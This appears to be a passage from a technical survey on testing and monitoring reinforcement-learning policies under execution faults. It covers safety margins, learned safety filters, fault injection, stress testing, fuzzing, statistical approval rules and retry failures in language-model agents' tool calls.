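The safety margin is the largest $n$ for which this loss stays within a tolerance that the user sets. Measuring it directly takes many simulations, so during operation Grushin and colleagues use a quicker substitute, the gap between the policy's ratings of its best and worst actions. A large gap suggests that the choice of action matters.

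To connect the two, they collected data from 1,000 games. At one moment in each game, they recorded the gap and simulated the effect of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. For each gap size, they found a loss that about 95 per cent of cases did not exceed. The resulting table converts the current gap into a cautious estimate of the safety margin. In held-out data, 93 to 100 per cent of cases stayed within the predicted loss.

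The main tests used Beamrider, an Atari game in which the player shoots at enemy ships. Grushin and colleagues trained one agent with A3C and another with APE-X, both standard algorithms, and compared the margins shortly before the agent's ship was destroyed with the average margin over all steps.

| Agent | Tolerated loss | Average margin | 4 steps before | 2 steps before | 1 step before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
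| A3C | 0.5 | 3.09 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| A3C | 1.0 | 9.20 | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 |
| APE-X | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| APE-X | 1.0 | 4.72 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 |

The riskiest 5 per cent of steps, those with the lowest margins, came immediately before 47 per cent of A3C's losses and 22 per cent of APE-X's. A supervisor who checked only those steps would miss the other losses. Most of the warnings would also be false alarms, because a game of 2,000 steps would produce 100 of them and only a few could come just before a loss.

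These percentages describe the last step before the loss, which is too late for a human, or a fallback that needs three steps, to intervene. A3C's margins were already well below average four steps before the loss, but APE-X's were close to normal.

Random actions can also be a poor model of a real fault. If the one-number system starts at 1 and its actuator sticks at +1 for three steps, the state reaches 5.37 and cannot recover. If the three actions are instead chosen at random from +1 and −1, this happens only one time in eight, because opposite pushes partly cancel. A margin of three random actions therefore does not mean that the agent could recover from three steps with a stuck actuator.

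### Predicting failure during a run

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate program to predict whether the current run will end in a safety violation. Its input is the agent's Q-values, which estimate the return after each possible action. The method rounds these values into bins and treats states with the same binned values as one. It then uses completed runs, labelled safe or unsafe, to learn which groups of states tend to come before a violation. The predictor is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

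At each step, the program estimates the probability of a violation, with a confidence interval. Raising an alarm only when the whole interval is above a threshold gives fewer false alarms than raising it as soon as the upper end crosses the threshold, but the alarm comes later. On three standard problems, Zolfagharian and colleagues report accurate predictions roughly halfway through a run, with a low rate of false alarms. This would leave far more time for a fallback than a warning one step ahead.

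Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when failures are rare. Suppose one flight in 1,000 would crash, and a monitor detects 95 per cent of those flights but also raises an alarm on 2 per cent of the safe ones. On average, it raises about 20 false alarms and 0.95 correct ones in 1,000 flights, so fewer than 5 per cent of its alarms are correct.

Execution failures can mislead both monitors, because a policy's ratings of its actions normally assume that the environment will carry them out. If a motor weakens, the ratings may look normal until the drone has drifted into a bad state. SMARLA can learn such patterns only if its training runs include similar faults. It also requires a deterministic policy with a discrete set of actions, so it does not apply directly to continuous motor commands.

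### A switching rule that adapts to its errors

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the switching threshold during the run. Their filter, ACoFi, uses a neural network that rates the future safety of a proposed action. A basic filter hands control to a backup policy whenever this rating falls below a fixed threshold. ACoFi also subtracts a margin for the network's recent errors:

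1. Before acting, the filter records the safety rating of the chosen action.
2. After the next camera image arrives, it calculates an updated rating and notes how much too optimistic the original was.
3. It sets the margin so that most of the past errors would fit within it.
4. If the latest error exceeded the margin, the filter becomes more cautious. Otherwise it relaxes slightly.

The last step works through an allowed error rate $\alpha_t$, which determines how many past errors the margin may leave uncovered:

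$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. In the car experiment, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, so each error above the margin lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and each error within it raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01. These changes balance when one prediction in five is wrong by more than the margin.

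This rule, adaptive conformal inference, guarantees that the long-run share of excessive errors approaches the target. If $\alpha_1$ is also 0.2, the share over $T$ steps can exceed the target by at most $17/T$, so its upper limit is 37 per cent after 100 steps and 21.7 per cent after 1,000. The guarantee doesn't restrict when the errors occur, so they could all fall at the most dangerous moments. It also compares the network's ratings only with later ratings from the same network. Huriot and colleagues therefore call it a soft guarantee, and they do not certify the backup policy.

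The tests ran the filter on a simulated car that steers past two obstacles using overhead images. Some tests added random changes to the speed, the steering or both. The steering noise was large enough to cancel a turn or double it, and it also affected the backup policy. The table shows averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps each. "Unsafe" steps are those that the network itself rated below the safety threshold.

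| Conditions | Unsafe steps: no filter | Unsafe steps: fixed threshold | Unsafe steps: ACoFi | Steps under backup: fixed threshold | Steps under backup: ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Random speed and steering | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

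ACoFi left fewer unsafe steps than the fixed threshold in every condition. The remaining unsafe steps are its misses, at least by the network's own ratings. Its false alarms are harder to count because nobody knows what would have happened without a switch. Under normal conditions, it used the backup for about 12 more steps per run than the fixed threshold did and had 1.2 fewer unsafe steps, so many of the extra switches were probably unnecessary. They did little harm here, because the car still reached its goal every time.

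The filters reduced performance much more in a harder driving task with movable obstacles. In runs of 1,000 steps, there were 140.1 unsafe steps with the fixed threshold and 19.9 with the most cautious version of ACoFi. The car reached 5.92 goals per run without a filter, 1.16 with the fixed threshold and 0.80 with that version of ACoFi. Both filters handed control to the backup policy for more than 40 per cent of the time, so a policy with no proof of safety did much of the driving.

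## Testing with injected faults, and what the tests prove

Proofs so far cover only small systems, so most of the evidence about trained policies has to come from tests. A fault-injection test deliberately causes a failure during a run and records what happens next. A series of these tests needs a plan that states which faults to inject, their severity, start time and duration, and the number of runs for each combination.

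*Avis* (2021), a tool that tests drone software by making its sensors fail, describes each test as a set of faults, each paired with its start time. The one-number system from earlier sections, with a gain of 0.7 and an actuator limit of 1, shows why the start time matters. A push moves the state to 1, and then several commands in a row are lost, either immediately or three steps later, when the policy has brought the state down to 0.125. The system has recovered once the state is back within 0.1 of the target.

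| Commands lost | Losses start at once | Losses start three steps later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | State reaches 2.07, recovers in 5 steps | State reaches 0.26, recovers in 2 steps |
| 8 | State reaches 4.30, recovers in 13 steps | State reaches 0.54, recovers in 3 steps |
| 9 | State reaches 5.16, no recovery | State reaches 0.65, recovers in 3 steps |
| 20 | No recovery | State reaches 4.79, recovers in 20 steps |

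Testers who always started the losses three steps after the push would conclude that the system survives 20 lost commands, when the true limit can be as low as 8. Recording recovery times as well as failures also gives some warning. Eight losses cause no failure in either column, but the jump in recovery time from 5 steps to 13 in the first column suggests that the limit is close.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Four faults, each with five severities, five start times and five durations, make 500 combinations, and testing each combination 20 times takes 10,000 runs. Testers therefore need a way to decide which faults matter most.

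### From hazards to tests

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is an established method of hazard analysis that treats accidents as failures of control rather than as chains of broken parts. RL-STPA, which Senczyszyn and colleagues tried out on their delivery drone, adapts it to learned policies:

1. List the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the constraints that rule the hazards out. For the drone, one loss is injury to a person, one hazard is flying too close to an obstacle, and the constraint is a separation of at least 0.25 m.
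2. Divide the mission into subtasks. A neural network has no separate modules for navigation and landing, so the analysis divides the flight instead, into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing.
3. Train the policy on the whole mission, but evaluate it on each subtask.
4. List the unsafe control actions. An action can be missing, unnecessary, badly timed, or wrong in strength or duration.
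5. Add noise, delays, wind and other disturbances to find out when these unsafe actions occur and what they lead to.
6. Use the results to set limits on where the drone may fly and to change the training. Then retrain and repeat the analysis from step 2.

The list in step 4 is useful for choosing which execution failures to inject, because each failure on it can turn a correct decision into an unsafe action. A lost command means the action never happens, a delay makes the action late, and a weak rotor makes it too weak.

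Senczyszyn and colleagues tested obstacle avoidance in five wind conditions, using sets of 20 flights.

| Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100 per cent |
| 2.25 m/s | 100 per cent |
| 4.5 m/s | 95 per cent |
| 9 m/s | 55 per cent |
| 18 m/s | 40 per cent |

They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s, around obstacles like those in its training. The true limit could be higher, because they tested no speed between 4.5 and 9 m/s, or lower, because 1 flight in 20 failed at 4.5 m/s. Success was also a weaker requirement than the constraint in step 1. All flights without wind counted as successful, although the drone sometimes came closer than 0.25 m to the tree. The published results cover wind and a different arrangement of trees, but not the actuator lag that the analysis also lists.

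In response to the tests, Senczyszyn and colleagues added a training stage of 3 million steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. The paper leaves the results for later work, but a slide presentation by Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, reports that the success rate rose from 55 to 95 per cent once training included wind. If both figures come from 20 flights, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 comparisons, so the improvement is probably real. The slides do not report whether the retrained drone still flew as well in calm air.

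### Checking that the fault took effect

An injected fault sometimes does nothing. Delaying commands to a stationary robot arm, for example, has no effect, and a careless test would count the run as evidence of robustness. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test framework that checks whether each fault occurred before judging the run, and that judges safety separately from task success.

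One study tested two kinds of robot policy on six simulated manipulation tasks with eight kinds of fault, including delayed commands and a gripper that opens too early. Of the 74 combinations of task, policy and fault that made sense, 63 produced valid evidence. In 82 valid runs, the robot violated a safety rule, for example by letting go of an object before the receiver was ready, but still completed its task, so a count of completed tasks would have recorded these runs as successes.

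The framework exposed the policies to safety problems about as often as randomly chosen valid faults did. But its coverage was more systematic, which helps a safety case because a reader can see which combinations the testers tried and which gave no usable result.

### Searching for rare failures

If failures are rare, random tests will mostly find nothing. Adaptive stress testing trains a second agent to cause a failure by choosing the disturbances, such as gusts or lost commands. This resembles the adversarial training described earlier, except that the policy under test stays fixed and the second agent prefers likely disturbances. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, state its goal as finding the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. In a simplified form, the second agent's reward is

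$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the system fails} \\ -\alpha - \beta d & \text{if the run ends without a failure} \\ \log P(a) & \text{at every other step,} \end{cases}$$

where $P(a)$ is the probability of the disturbance $a$ in normal use, $d$ measures how far the run was from failing, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are penalties. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that fail, the most probable one has the highest reward.

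Suppose each command in the one-number system gets lost with probability 0.1. A lost command adds $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.30$ to the second agent's reward, and a delivered one adds $\ln 0.9 \approx -0.11$. From a state of 1, the most probable failure is nine losses in a row, which total −20.7. Nine delivered commands total −0.95, so the penalty $\alpha$ must be at least about 20, or the second agent would do better by letting every command through.

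Koren and colleagues point out that no other failure can be more probable than the most probable one. This limit applies to each sequence separately. A million different failure sequences, each with a probability of one in a billion, would together cause a failure in one run out of 1,000. The search can also settle on a local optimum, and it needs accurate models of everything in the scenario.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes the method's use on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions. The search found several categories of near-collision, and the results became part of the certification case.

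*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies this search for failures to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulated scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of the car's position. The noise is a sensor fault, but the same search works for disturbances to actions.

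| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2,000 | 0 per cent |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6 per cent |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1 per cent |

Diffusion-based sampling trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise found so far and then draws new examples from it. It produced far fewer collisions than adaptive stress testing, but the noise that caused them was much more probable and the collisions were more varied. Four of its nine collisions were unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it could, so only the other five count as failures of the planner.

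### Fuzzing

Fuzzing is a software testing method that runs a program on huge numbers of varied inputs and keeps those that make it fail. For a reinforcement learning agent, the input is usually a starting state or the layout of the environment. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared five fuzzing methods with random testing on three tasks. They gave each method 12 hours per task and ran the experiment five times. The table shows the average results for a driving agent in the CARLA simulator, where a "crash" is a collision or a failure to arrive in time. The last column gives the number of distinct patterns in the crashes.

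| Method | How it chooses tests | Tests | Crashes found | Crashes per test | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No guidance | 2,377 | 157 | 6.6 per cent | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | Alters inputs to which the reward is sensitive | 1,909 | 291 | 15.2 per cent | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | Prefers unfamiliar situations | 2,217 | 140 | 6.3 per cent | 7.4 |
| G-Model | Generates unusual inputs with a diffusion model | 2,380 | 188 | 7.9 per cent | 10.4 |
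| SeqDivFuzz | Stops runs that resemble earlier ones | 2,067 | 77 | 3.8 per cent | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | Looks for crashes with different behaviour | 2,175 | 195 | 9.0 per cent | 4.2 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes but the fewest patterns, so many of its crashes were probably variations on the same weakness. Its results also varied widely between repetitions. The methods rarely found crashes from the same starting inputs, which suggests that each misses much of what the others find.

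Random testing compared well with the other methods. On a two-legged walking task, it found 8,026 crashes, second only to MDPFuzz with 11,945, while SeqDivFuzz found 97. Random testing spends no time choosing tests, so it can run more of them. Guidance helped more in the driving task, where the space of possible inputs is much larger.

Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, more reliable policy could complete the same task. Fault-injection tests need a similar check, because some faults, such as the loss of all of a drone's rotors, make the task impossible for any policy. The fuzzing tests varied starting conditions and did not inject execution failures, but the same methods could search over the type, size and timing of a fault.

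### Why found failures give no failure rate

The crash ratios in the table range from 3.8 to 15.2 per cent, although all six methods tested the same agent, because the ratio depends on how each method chooses its tests. For the same reason, the stress tests of the truck do not show that it crashes in 94.6 per cent of cut-ins.

Importance sampling can turn the results of a search into a failure rate if the testers know how probable each test was, both in the search and in normal use. Each failure then counts in proportion to the ratio of these probabilities:

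$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the sequence of disturbances in run $i$, $P$ is its probability in normal use and $Q$ is its probability in the search.

In the one-number system, nine lost commands in a row have a probability of $0.1^9$, or one in a billion. Random testing would need about a billion nine-step runs to see one failure. If the testers raise the loss probability to 0.7, about 404 runs out of 10,000 fail. Each of these failures has a weight of $(0.1/0.7)^9$, or about 1 in 40 million, so the estimate is

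$$\frac{404}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{40{,}353{,}607} \approx 10^{-9}.$$

The answer is correct, and its standard error is only about 5 per cent.

Reducing the number of test runs is also useful at less extreme failure rates. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives a failure rate of 0.00036 for one robot policy. At that rate, random testing would take about 2,800 runs on average to produce one failure and about 280,000 to produce 100.

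All failures in the nine-step example have the same weight. If the weights vary greatly, a few failures dominate the sum and the estimate becomes unreliable, as *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes for language models. Reweighting also can't account for failures that the search never produces. For example, a search that injects only lost commands gives no information about stuck actuators. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) states that the method can fail when the search covers the conditions of normal use poorly. According to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), common search methods usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures.

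Many fuzzers produce each input through a long series of random changes to earlier ones, so nobody can calculate $Q$ for them. The crashes they trigger are useful for finding and repairing weaknesses, but a failure rate has to be estimated from separate tests.

### How many runs without a failure are enough

Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ in each run, independently of the other runs. The probability that $n$ runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. Testers who see no failures can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, any $p$ for which such a clean result would have a probability below 5 per cent. The limit is therefore the value of $p$ at which

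$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. For 1 in 10,000, it takes about 30,000. If one run fails, showing the 1 in 1,000 rate takes about 4,700 runs in total, and if two fail, it takes about 6,300, provided the testers chose the total in advance.

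Small tests look weak by this standard. The drone succeeded in all 20 flights without wind, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. It succeeded in 19 of 20 flights in 4.5 m/s wind, which is compatible with a rate of up to 22 per cent. The 2,000 random truck runs without a collision support a collision rate below 0.15 per cent, but only for the scenario and noise model tested.

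The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and represent the intended use. In a deterministic simulator, repeating the same flight 3,000 times gives no more information than flying it once. If 3,000 flights share only 30 recorded wind patterns, the result may depend heavily on those 30 patterns.

A claim about how an agent handles a fault needs test runs with that fault injected. If a rotor is weak in 1 per cent of flights, 3,000 ordinary flights include only about 30 with a weak rotor. Even if the agent completes all 30 without failure, they show only, at 95 per cent confidence, that its failure rate with a weak rotor is below about 10 per cent.

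Fault injection can greatly reduce the number of test flights needed. Suppose maintenance records show that a rotor weakens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 flights. Thirty successful flights with an injected weak rotor support a crash rate of at most 0.1 when the rotor is weak, and therefore an overall crash rate from this cause of at most $0.001 \times 0.1$, or 1 in 10,000. Supporting the same figure with ordinary flights would take about 30,000 of them. The smaller number is enough only if the records are good and the injected fault behaves like a real one.

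Testing more faults raises the chance that at least one limit is wrong. If ten faults each have their own limit at 95 per cent confidence, that chance can be as high as 50 per cent. Raising the confidence for each fault to 99.5 per cent lowers that maximum to 5 per cent. The rule then becomes $p \approx 5.3/n$, so each fault needs almost 80 per cent more runs for the same limit.

### Why retraining restarts the count

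The failure probability $p$ applies to one fixed policy. If a drone crashes on its 3,000th test flight and the developers retrain its policy, the 2,999 earlier successes are evidence about the old policy, not the new one. Retraining may remove the cause of the crash and create new causes of failure in other situations.

Kang and colleagues found evidence of this when they fine-tuned the walking agent on the crashes each fuzzer found. They tested the agent before and after fine-tuning on the same 1,000 randomly chosen configurations. The original agent failed on 1.6 per cent of them.

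| Source of the crashes used for fine-tuning | Change in crashes found by the same fuzzer | Failure rate afterwards | New failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | −19.5 per cent | 1.3 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| QDFuzz | −41.5 per cent | 1.9 per cent | 1.5 per cent |
| Random testing | −8.1 per cent | 2.6 per cent | 2.0 per cent |

Repairing the agent with crashes from QDFuzz did not lower its failure rate on the random configurations, although QDFuzz then found 41.5 per cent fewer crashes, which made this repair appear to be the best. The failure rate rose from 1.6 to 1.9 per cent. That is a difference of only three configurations and could be due to chance, but most of the repaired agent's failures were new. Repairing the agent with crashes from CureFuzz increased the number of crashes that random testing found by 47.8 per cent.

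Old tests are worth repeating after an update because they show whether the repair worked and whether the agent has kept its earlier abilities. But if the developers used those tests in training or chose the repair to pass them, they need fresh runs to support a new failure rate.

Testing many policies also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. Suppose developers train 20 policies that all fail in 1 run out of 1,000, and they accept any policy that completes 3,000 runs without a failure. Each policy has about a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. A safety case should therefore report how many policies the developers tested, including those they rejected.

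### Bayesian approval of landing controllers

*Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) calculates the probability that a controller meets a reliability target. A simulated landing counts as safe if the aircraft's position, vertical speed, horizontal speed and pitch are all within limits and both landing legs touch the ground. Starting conditions, disturbances, sensor noise and actuator response vary at random.

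The method starts with a uniform prior, which treats every reliability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After $S$ safe and $F$ unsafe landings, the reliability $p$ has a Beta distribution:

$$p \sim \text{Beta}(1+S,\,1+F), \qquad q = \mathbb{P}(p \ge 0.95 \mid S, F).$$

The approval probability $q$ is the probability that at least 95 per cent of landings would be safe. After each run, the rule approves the controller if $q$ is at least 0.95, rejects it if $q$ is at most 0.05, and otherwise continues. It makes no decision before run 30 and stops at run 100. The formula gives these values after 100 runs:

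| Unsafe landings in 100 | Approval probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.24 |

A controller therefore needs at least 99 safe landings out of 100 for approval at that point, although the target is only 95 per cent. One controller, trained with PPO for 10 million steps, had an observed success rate of 95.7 per cent. It would have passed a simple comparison with the target, but its approval probability was 0.57, so the decision was to continue testing. A controller trained with SAC for 2 million steps had a success rate of 99 per cent and an approval probability of 0.96, and was approved under the rule.

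In the PPO results, reward generally rose during training, but the rate of safe landings fluctuated. It was 89.8 per cent after 2 million steps, 78.9 per cent after 4 million, 94.1 per cent after 7 million and 87.2 per cent after 8 million. Some of this variation is probably chance, but individual landings with a high reward could also be unsafe. The reward adds up performance over the whole flight, whereas a safe landing has to meet every touchdown limit, so a smooth approach can earn a high reward and still end in a hard landing.

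Checking after every run makes mistaken approvals more common. If a controller's true reliability is just below 95 per cent, testers who decide once, after 100 runs, would approve it about 4 per cent of the time. Under the sequential rule, they would approve it after 58 runs with no failures or 92 runs with one failure, and the chance of one or the other is about 8 per cent. Jiang and Yang leave to future work the question of how often the method approves unreliable controllers. They also report that the SAC controller was approved after 74 runs, which doesn't match the stated rule, because a controller with no failures would have been approved after 58 runs and one with a single failure would have needed 92.

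The result depends on the runs being independent and on the chosen operating conditions, and the aircraft model is a simple two-dimensional one. The target is also modest, because a controller that meets it may still land unsafely once in 20 attempts. For a target of 99.9 per cent, the same method would require about 3,000 runs without a failure, which matches the rule of three.

### DEPLOY-RL: deploy, reject or abstain

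Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, combine fault testing, statistics and a fallback controller in one decision procedure. They tested it on a simulated paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. In the paper mill, the stress conditions are sensor noise, delayed actions and slow drift. Each combination of conditions $x$ gets a score:

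$$f(x) = 1 - \left(0.5\,v + 0.3\,\text{CVaR}_{0.05} + 0.2\,\frac{t_{\text{rec}}}{H}\right).$$

Here $v$ is the rate of safety violations, CVaR is the average severity of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, and $t_{\text{rec}}/H$ is the recovery time as a fraction of the run. A score below 0.8 fails. For example, values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25 give a score of 0.84, which passes.

A weighted sum lets a good result on one measure make up for a bad one on another. A policy that never recovers but has no violations and no tail risk scores exactly 0.8 and passes. A policy with a violation rate of 40 per cent would also score 0.8 and pass if the other two terms were zero, though so many violations would probably raise the CVaR. For a plant where a single violation can be dangerous, a separate limit on each measure would be safer.

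The procedure has three stages:

1. A search tests each policy mainly in conditions where the score is close to 0.8, where it is uncertain, or which are likely in normal use. This took 152 simulated runs per policy, compared with 280 to 320 for two of the alternatives.
2. A neural network uses the search results to produce a risk estimate $\hat p$ for the policy. The procedure adds a safety margin $m$, based on the network's errors on 500 other policies.
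3. The rule deploys the policy if $\hat p + m$ is at most 0.05 and rejects it if $\hat p$ alone is above 0.05. Otherwise it abstains, and a conventional controller runs the plant.

Of the policies that the rule approved, 4.4 per cent turned out to be unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best alternative. The rule gave a definite answer for 88.6 per cent of policies and abstained on the rest. Abstention was the most important part of the design, since removing it raised the rate of false approvals to 16.4 per cent.

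### What the DEPLOY-RL guarantee covers

Jang and colleagues prove a limit on false approvals:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{the policy is approved and unsafe}) \le 0.10.$$

A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5 per cent of the sampled conditions, so even a correctly approved policy may fail in one case out of 20.

The limit applies to the share of all policies that are both approved and unsafe. Suppose the rule judges 1,000 policies and approves 200, of which 100 are unsafe. The guarantee holds because those 100 are 10 per cent of all the policies judged, yet half of the approved policies are unsafe. An operator needs to know how likely an approved policy is to be unsafe. In the experiments, 4.4 per cent of approved policies were unsafe, but the theorem does not guarantee that rate.

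The guarantee is also an average over policies, so it doesn't mean that a particular policy has a 90 per cent probability of being safe. It requires the new policy to come from the same source as the 500 used to set the margin, which came from 18 training configurations with 28 random seeds each. Developers break this requirement if they train 50 policies and submit the one with the highest return, or if they keep retraining until one passes the rule.

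The margin calculation limits what $\hat p$ can mean. For each of the 500 policies, the error is $\max(0,\, y-\hat p)$, where $y$ is 1 for an unsafe policy and 0 for a safe one, and the margin is the 451st smallest error. Suppose 100 of the policies are unsafe, each fails in 20 per cent of conditions, and the network correctly estimates 0.2 for each. Their errors are then 0.8, so the margin is also 0.8 and the rule can never approve a policy. To get a usable margin in this example, the network must give at least 51 of the unsafe policies an estimate of 0.95 or more. Its output must therefore classify a policy as safe or unsafe rather than estimate how often it fails. If fewer than 50 of the 500 policies are unsafe, the margin is zero and the rule never abstains.

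The guarantee holds only for the simulator and the chosen mix of 70 per cent normal and 30 per cent stressful conditions. When the conditions shifted by 10 per cent, false approvals rose from 4.4 to 7.2 per cent, and with a 30 per cent shift they reached 19.4 per cent. Regular recalibration reduced this to 9.2 per cent, but someone has to notice the shift and collect new data.

Jang and colleagues recommend checking the simulator against the plant and running the policy in shadow mode first. In shadow mode, the policy receives live data and computes its commands while another controller operates the plant. This can reveal unfamiliar inputs and strange decisions at little risk, but it provides almost no evidence about execution failures because the plant never carries out the policy's commands.

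## Language-model agents and failed tool calls

A language-model agent acts by writing text. To book a flight, it writes a tool call that names the booking tool, the date and the destination. A separate program, the runtime, sends the request to the airline's system and adds the reply to the conversation. The agent then writes its next call. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this process as a Markov decision process. The state is the task plus the history of calls and replies, and the action is the text the model writes.

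Reinforcement learning starts from a model that can already write fluently and adjusts its weights to earn more reward. The reward often comes only at the end of a task, for example 1 for the right booking and 0 for anything else. Training commonly runs the same task several times and compares the results. If three of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.375, so each success is 0.625 above average and each failure is 0.375 below. The model's weights are then adjusted to make the text of the successful attempts more likely and the text of the failed attempts less likely.

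If the tools always work during training, the model gets no practice recovering from failed calls. If they sometimes fail at random, an attempt at a task can earn a reward of 0 because of an outage, even when every choice the model made was sensible. Training then discourages those choices, and it takes many attempts for such accidents to average out.

### What can go wrong with a tool call

| Failure | What the agent receives | What happened |
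|---|---|---|
| Error message | A notice that the service is unavailable | Usually nothing |
| Timeout | No reply within the time limit | The request may or may not have taken effect |
| Partial effect | An error, or sometimes a success message | The airline booked the flight but not the seat |
| Lost confirmation | No reply | The action succeeded |
| Stale or wrong result | A normal-looking reply | The tool returned yesterday's price |

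A lost confirmation looks to the agent like any other timeout. A stale result is more like a sensor fault than an actuator fault, because it corrupts the agent's information but not its action. Agents use tool calls both to act and to observe, so tests of these agents usually include both kinds of fault.

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) points out that similar symptoms can have different causes. A call may fail because the agent wrote a wrong argument, because the service was unavailable, or because the reply was malformed and the agent didn't check it. A wrong argument is a bad choice by the policy, not an execution failure, and retrying the call unchanged won't help.

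*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of 15 tools, found many cases in which the service worked but gave only a partial view of its data, for example because of limits on fields, filters or pages of results. An agent that treats the first page of results as the whole list will be wrong without seeing an error. The audit's cases are illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

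### Retries and duplicated actions

Suppose a task takes 50 calls and each fails with probability 2 per cent, independently of the others. The probability that all of them succeed is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36.$$

If the agent retries each failed call once, a call fails for good only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of $0.02^2 = 0.0004$. The probability that the agent gets a confirmation for every call is then

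$$(1-0.0004)^{50} \approx 0.98.$$

Now suppose that half the failures are lost confirmations. In 1 per cent of calls the action has already happened when the agent retries, and the retry takes effect with probability 0.99. The probability of at least one duplicated action is

$$1-(1-0.01\times 0.99)^{50} \approx 0.39.$$

The agent receives all its confirmations in 98 per cent of tasks, but it both receives them all and carries out each action exactly once in only about 60 per cent. Repeating a payment does harm, unlike repeating a search.

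The 98 per cent figure also depends on retries being independent. If one failure in ten lasts until the end of the task, for example because the provider has withdrawn the tool, a single retry raises the share of fully confirmed tasks to only about 89 per cent.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, list three risky responses for an agent that doesn't know whether its payment went through. Sending the payment again may pay the invoice twice, assuming success may leave it unpaid, and requesting a refund may return money that nobody paid. Waiting avoids all three risks but leaves the task unfinished.

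### Checking, repeating safely and undoing

Before resending a payment, the agent can query the service to see whether the payment already exists. This requires a tool that returns up-to-date payment status. If the original request is slow and still on its way, the check finds nothing and the retry creates a duplicate.

Another remedy is to make actions idempotent, so that repeating them has no further effect. Setting a room's temperature to 20 degrees is idempotent, but raising it by 2 degrees is not. For payments, the runtime can attach the same identifier to the original request and the retry. The service then detects the duplicate and returns the original result without paying again.

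Undoing an action is the least dependable remedy. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, but the total is over budget. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight. Even a successful cancellation may come too late if somebody has already acted on the booking.

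Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested the first two remedies by deliberately losing or delaying confirmations. The experiment replayed tool calls that language models had written earlier, so it tested the runtime and not the models' judgement. A separate record in the target system counted what had really happened. These are the results on Linux, with 100 trials for each runtime:

| Runtime | Repeated actions | Outcome still unknown | Eventually succeeded |
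|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three simpler runtimes | 66 | 100 | 0 |
| Idempotency and a log, no state check after the fault | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Idempotency, a log and a state check | 0 | 0 | 100 |

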